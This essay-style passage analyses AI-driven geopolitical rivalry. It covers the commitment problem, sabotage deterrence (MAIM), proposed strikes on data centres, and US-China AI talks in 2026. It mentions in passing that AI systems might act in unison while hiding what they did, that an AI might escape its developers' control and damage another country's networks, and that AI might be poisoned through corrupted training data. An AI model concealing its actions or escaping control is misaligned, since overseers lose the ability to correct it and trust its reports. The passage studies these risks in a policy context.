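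AI could also be a better check than people are if its developers train it to refuse illegal orders, because every copy would then refuse. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, whereas a president can't change an officer corps that quickly. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that AI systems could act in unison at superhuman speed while hiding what they did. The Senate has to approve the most senior officials but not ordinary employees, because the harm any one employee can do is limited. The institute sees a case for extending the Senate's role to the government's major AI deployments, since an AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

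These dangers weigh against the first option, restricting access. If only the government and a few chosen companies have the best model, rivals can't use it to attack anyone, but Congress, the courts and the opposition party can't use it to keep up with the president. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access before an election and withholds it from the other's. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. That would mean giving lawyers and judges strong models while keeping those models from foreign intelligence services, which is possible but not easy.

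Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States and subject those used elsewhere to legislation and to oversight by courts and senior human commanders. Such rules would protect Americans more than they would protect a rival. Much of what a president might do to coerce China would be legal, or arguably legal, under American law, so AI trained to refuse only unlawful orders would carry it out. A human officer who thought a lawful order reckless could still resign or warn Congress.

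## What the trailing government might do

A government that has fallen behind in AI can't count on judges, allies or army officers in the leading country to protect it. It may still be strong enough to resist, but it will be less able to once the leader's AI matures. Political scientists have studied such situations for decades because these conditions can push two states into a war that both would prefer to avoid.

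### The commitment problem

Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things both sides value, there should nearly always be some peaceful division of the disputed prize that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to agree on it is that a state growing stronger can't commit itself to not exploiting its strength later. It may sincerely promise moderation, but no court will enforce the promise, and its government may change. The weakening state may therefore fight now, even though both would do better if the promise held.

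The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a rising state can keep its rival content with concessions along the way if power shifts slowly, but may have nothing large enough to offer if power shifts far enough and fast enough.

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. If the trailing state attacks now, it expects half the prize in each period from then on, minus a one-time loss of 0.2. If it waits, the leader's AI matures in the next period, and the trailing state's share drops to 0.1 until the lead ends, then returns to half.

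The leader can offer at most the whole prize today, which is worth 1. Fighting would bring the follower 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 today, so accepting the offer would leave it 0.7 better off. But it would then lose 0.4 in every period of the lead. With a discount factor of 0.9, the follower values a gain in the next period at 90 per cent of the same gain today, a gain in the period after that at 81 per cent, and so on.

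| Length of the lead | What the follower loses by waiting | Does war pay if the leader offers the whole prize today? |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 0.68 | No, but only just |
| Three periods | 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.98 | Yes |
| Permanent | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 | Yes |

A real leader would be unlikely to offer the whole prize. If it offered three-quarters, accepting would be worth only 0.45 more to the follower than fighting, and a two-period lead would be enough to cause war. War is less likely if the follower doubts that an attack would work. If it thought it had only an even chance of stopping the leader's AI, attacking would save it an average of 0.49 over a three-period lead, and it would do better to accept an offer of the whole prize.

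Nuclear weapons change the result. Suppose the damage war would do to the follower rose from 0.2 to 5, the value of the entire prize for five periods. Fighting would then leave it with −4.5 today. Even if the leader offered nothing, peace would be better by 4.5, which is more than the 3.6 the follower would lose to a permanent lead. A real nuclear war would do far more damage. The exception is a government that expects the leader to destroy it anyway, because it may see little difference between losing a war and waiting.

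A lead that both sides expect to be temporary gives the follower less reason to strike, because it can make small concessions, wait, and recover its position later. The leader, however, has to use its advantage before it disappears. It might demand something that would outlast the lead, such as territory or the closure of the follower's AI laboratories. A follower that expects such a demand won't regard the lead as temporary, and a leader that doesn't plan to make one can't easily prove it.

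The follower has to act on its beliefs about the lead, which may be wrong. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. If Weisiger is right that people easily overstate the military gains from AGI, a follower could start a war over an advantage the leader would never have gained.

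### Seven possible responses

| Response | What the follower might gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up | A shorter lead | Too slow if the leader is pulling away |
| Spy | The leader's methods, and warning of what is coming | Discovery leads to tighter security or retaliation |
| Harden its nuclear forces | Protection that doesn't depend on good AI | New submarines and missiles take years, and alarm the leader |
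| Seek allies | Markets, chips and diplomatic support | Few allies can help to build frontier AI |
| Sabotage the leader's AI | Delay, at a modest cost | The leader may trace it, and its other laboratories carry on |
| Attack openly | A longer delay | Possible nuclear war |
| Accommodate the leader | Peace, and perhaps a share of the benefits | The leader may ask for more |

Catching up, spying, hardening nuclear forces and finding allies all reduce the harm a lead can do, and so the reason to attack. Suppose a more secure nuclear arsenal let the follower in the example keep 0.3 of the prize during the lead instead of 0.1. It would then lose 0.49 from a three-period lead instead of 0.98, and would no longer be better off going to war. China is already enlarging its arsenal, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at about 320 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025. Fear of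 AI probably had little to do with that decision, but the extra warheads would still reduce the harm a rival's lead could do.

The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China might not mind losing the race to AGI. It could let the Americans make the discoveries, steal what it can, and rely on being better at applying the technology. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy what China was hoping to copy.

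The trailing government might accommodate the leader, as great powers have done before. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, which left the United States free to build one alone. Two years later, the British member of a tribunal sided with the Americans against Canada over the border of Alaska. Neither concession endangered Britain, and London was more worried about Germany. Beijing would find it much harder to give way over Taiwan, and either Beijing or Washington would find it hard to give up its own AI programme.

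### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that might let one state dominate the rest. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to interfere because the rival could either use the AI to dictate terms to everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

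The paper describes a ladder of increasingly drastic actions:

1. Espionage, such as reading a laboratory's internal messages or breaking into its employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the laboratory may not realise that anyone has interfered.
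3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, for example with missiles.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, even without an agreement, because data centres are so hard to protect. Nobody can reliably defend an above-ground building from hypersonic missiles. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

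They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence and to give both sides a reason to accept inspections, since a state is less likely to lose its project if it can show that the project is harmless. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions they consider more serious than others, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They base the last proposal on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

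#### What critics doubt

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects the main objections and divides the prediction into three claims. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that China attacks American AI effectively enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, about a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. The probability that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent. Delaney makes clear that his estimates are guesses, but they show where people disagree.

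Several of the objections concern the lack of a clear line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a laboratory can automate its research a little more each month without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can work too. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than if it knew that NATO would never shoot. A state can also show where its limits are by starting with small attacks. However, the United States might not believe such a signal from China, because China has a long history of issuing "final warnings" and then doing little.

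The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is mixed. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their example of covert sabotage, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. Both attacks bought time, but the Israeli one also made Iraq more determined. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but didn't, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with.

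Sabotage is most useful against a short lead. A six-month delay would erase today's American lead, but if the leader were four years ahead, the follower would have to repeat the attack many times. But a follower also has the least reason to fear a short lead. And because other American companies are only slightly behind the leading one, China would have to delay several at once without starting a war.

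MAIM also requires each side to leave its own AI somewhat exposed. Delaney notes that people who favour the standoff should oppose the highest level of security for AI laboratories, because rivals need to see inside them. Weaker security would also make theft easier, so a leader that followed this advice would give up part of its lead.

### American plans for a Chinese lead

The United States might one day be the trailing state. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers that possibility in *Superpowers and AGI*, his August 2026 report for CNAS. He thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, and cites its progress in robotics. He wants Washington to have diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options ready in case China comes close to AGI first. The military options include bombing the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly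 before China finishes building the system.

Stokes calls such strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, and he doesn't recommend ordering them now. Speaking about the report in September, he urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need. The United States could also steal the Chinese system, and he thinks China's alleged thefts of American technology would justify doing so. But he concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies haven't been set up to steal technical secrets.

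The arms analyst William Hartung called the idea of striking Chinese data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, quoted the phrase in its headline. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) describes AGI as a hypothetical technology that nobody has yet built, and objects that Stokes would treat it as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure. It acknowledges that a think tank's report isn't government policy, but says that discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere.

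The trailing government might attack the leader's data centres. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attacker might regard an American data centre in the Gulf as a safer target than one in Texas, because destroying it wouldn't mean attacking American soil.

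A government can reasonably plan for a danger before it arrives, but Stokes's argument applies equally to the other side. If the prospect of China reaching AGI first could justify strikes on Chinese data centres, Chinese planners can say the same about American ones, and the United States is currently closer to AGI.

### Racing as a cause of war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this symmetry to argue against racing. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If both assumptions hold, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its own existence and might attack before the project was complete.

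They find only three ways for the United States to race without running a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they wouldn't be racing for it. The United States might keep the project secret, but that would be very hard with such a large project. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case the race would be close and the United States could lose.

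A rival could try a limited attack, short of all-out nuclear war, and hope that neither side let the fighting spread. Suppose the follower in the earlier example could stop the leader's AI at a direct loss of 0.2, with a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 100. Its average loss from attacking would be 1.2. Attacking would leave the follower 1.7 worse off now than accepting the whole prize today, so it would be worthwhile to stop a permanent lead, which would leave the follower 3.6 worse off, but not a three-period lead, which would leave it 0.98 worse off. With these invented numbers, a government that believed the lead was permanent would accept a nuclear war risk of up to almost 3 per cent.

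Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would strike. Officials have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the leader, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

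They also see ways for a race to cause war without a deliberate attack on AI. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side may believe it would win. One side may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks. The dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories makes these risks worse.

These arguments are conditional. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, or who wants an American lead for commercial reasons, can reject the first assumption and has less reason to fear a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who say the winner will control the world but expect the loser to wait for that to happen.

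### Does Beijing believe in a decisive lead?

Chinese leaders think AI is important. A 2017 development plan from China's cabinet, the State Council, called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon.

Most of China's official AI plans are about using AI throughout the economy. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. CNAS finds that AGI has become a higher priority for Beijing but not its overriding goal.

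Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a step toward superintelligence. Neither man speaks for the government, and both were competing for engineers and investors.

American analysts also disagree about what Xi Jinping means. In July 2026, a year after China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, he gave a speech presenting China as the leader of a new global order for AI. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, interprets the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI. The speech does not have to mean that, because a government can want to write the world's AI rules without expecting a few months' lead to decide the fate of its rival.

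China's conduct is better evidence of what its leaders expect from AI than their speeches are. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington had allowed them to buy. A government that expected the next few years of AI to decide its survival would probably have taken every chip it could get. Supporting Chinese chipmakers instead makes more sense if the leaders expect a long contest. A secret AI project could exist alongside these policies, but it would need the same scarce chips.

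The available evidence suggests that Beijing does not yet believe that an AI lead could be decisive, or not strongly enough to act on it. That makes a Chinese preventive attack unlikely for now, but beliefs can change quickly, as the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview showed. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if enough Americans insist that a race is under way. A government that had ignored the danger for years might also have less time to find a peaceful response once it noticed.

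### Making an attack less attractive

In a chapter on preventing attacks on AI, Mueller divides the leader's options into protecting its AI, threatening to retaliate, and giving its rival reasons to prefer peace.

Protection works even if the rival doesn't believe the leader's threats. The leader can spread its computing power over many sites, guard against insiders and keep copies of important models. But it has to pay for these measures before any attack, and the rival can look for whatever is left unprotected. Protection is also less effective when attacks are cheap, because a hacker who fails can try again.

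Threats require fewer resources if they work, but the leader has to know whom to punish. A missile strike would be obvious, whereas a failed training run might be the result of sabotage or a software bug. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to frighten a trailing state. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take a queen. China might consider the loss of its own weaker AI a good trade for disabling America's. The United States would have to threaten something China valued more, and China might doubt that the United States would risk a larger war over a damaged data centre.

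The leading country could reduce its rival's motive to attack by reassuring it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought that peace had become worse for them than a war they might well lose, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders thinking much the same if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. He recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating the military and coercive power of AGI. The US government has trouble following this advice because AI companies attract investors by exaggerating that power, and the president himself has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

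A leader can't pursue all three approaches fully. A data centre deep inside a mountain is well protected, but building one also signals to the rival that the leader is preparing to go ahead whatever anyone else thinks. Sharing technology may calm the rival but also improve its ability to attack. Being able to identify an attacker has fewer drawbacks, because it strengthens deterrence without threatening anyone who stays peaceful.

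### Verification and shared benefits

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma", in which each state would prefer both to hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections could raise its confidence above that level.

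The result depends on each government ranking racing while its rival holds back below mutual restraint, because racing risks war or losing control of the AI. A government that was confident of winning safely might instead value racing alone at 5. It would then do better by racing, whatever it expected its rival to do, and would need some reason beyond inspections to hold back, such as the threat of sabotage.

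Researchers disagree about what inspectors could find. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe counter that military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to examine each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware.

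Both may be right about different kinds of agreement. A limit on the size of training runs should be easier to check than a ban on military uses, because it is probably easier to notice hundreds of thousands of chips working on one run than to tell whether the finished model will design medicines or guide missiles. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so such a limit might work only for some years.

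Verification can show only that the leader is keeping its promise today, so it doesn't remove the commitment problem. But it can give the follower time to react if the leader breaks that promise later. If a secret project needs a year to produce a dangerous advantage and inspectors would discover it within three months, the follower has at least nine months to respond and less reason to attack on suspicion.

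Mueller thinks shared benefits help most when they continue for as long as the rival behaves well. A yearly supply of computing power gives the rival more to lose than a single gift would. Delaney mentions a more unusual promise the United States could make, which is to train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a version without that rule. This would directly address the commitment problem, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would need some way to check that the rule was there.

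#### The talks of 2026

Before the September summit between Trump and Xi, Stokes said the best outcome he could imagine on AI was for both sides to call the talks constructive. They achieved slightly more. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States afterwards announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. If one country's AI system escaped its developers' control and damaged the other's networks, officials could use the channel to explain that it wasn't an attack, though the other government might not believe them.

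The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Neither government announced inspections or any limit on how far ahead its AI could get, so the talks did not address the trailing government's basic worry.

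Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.
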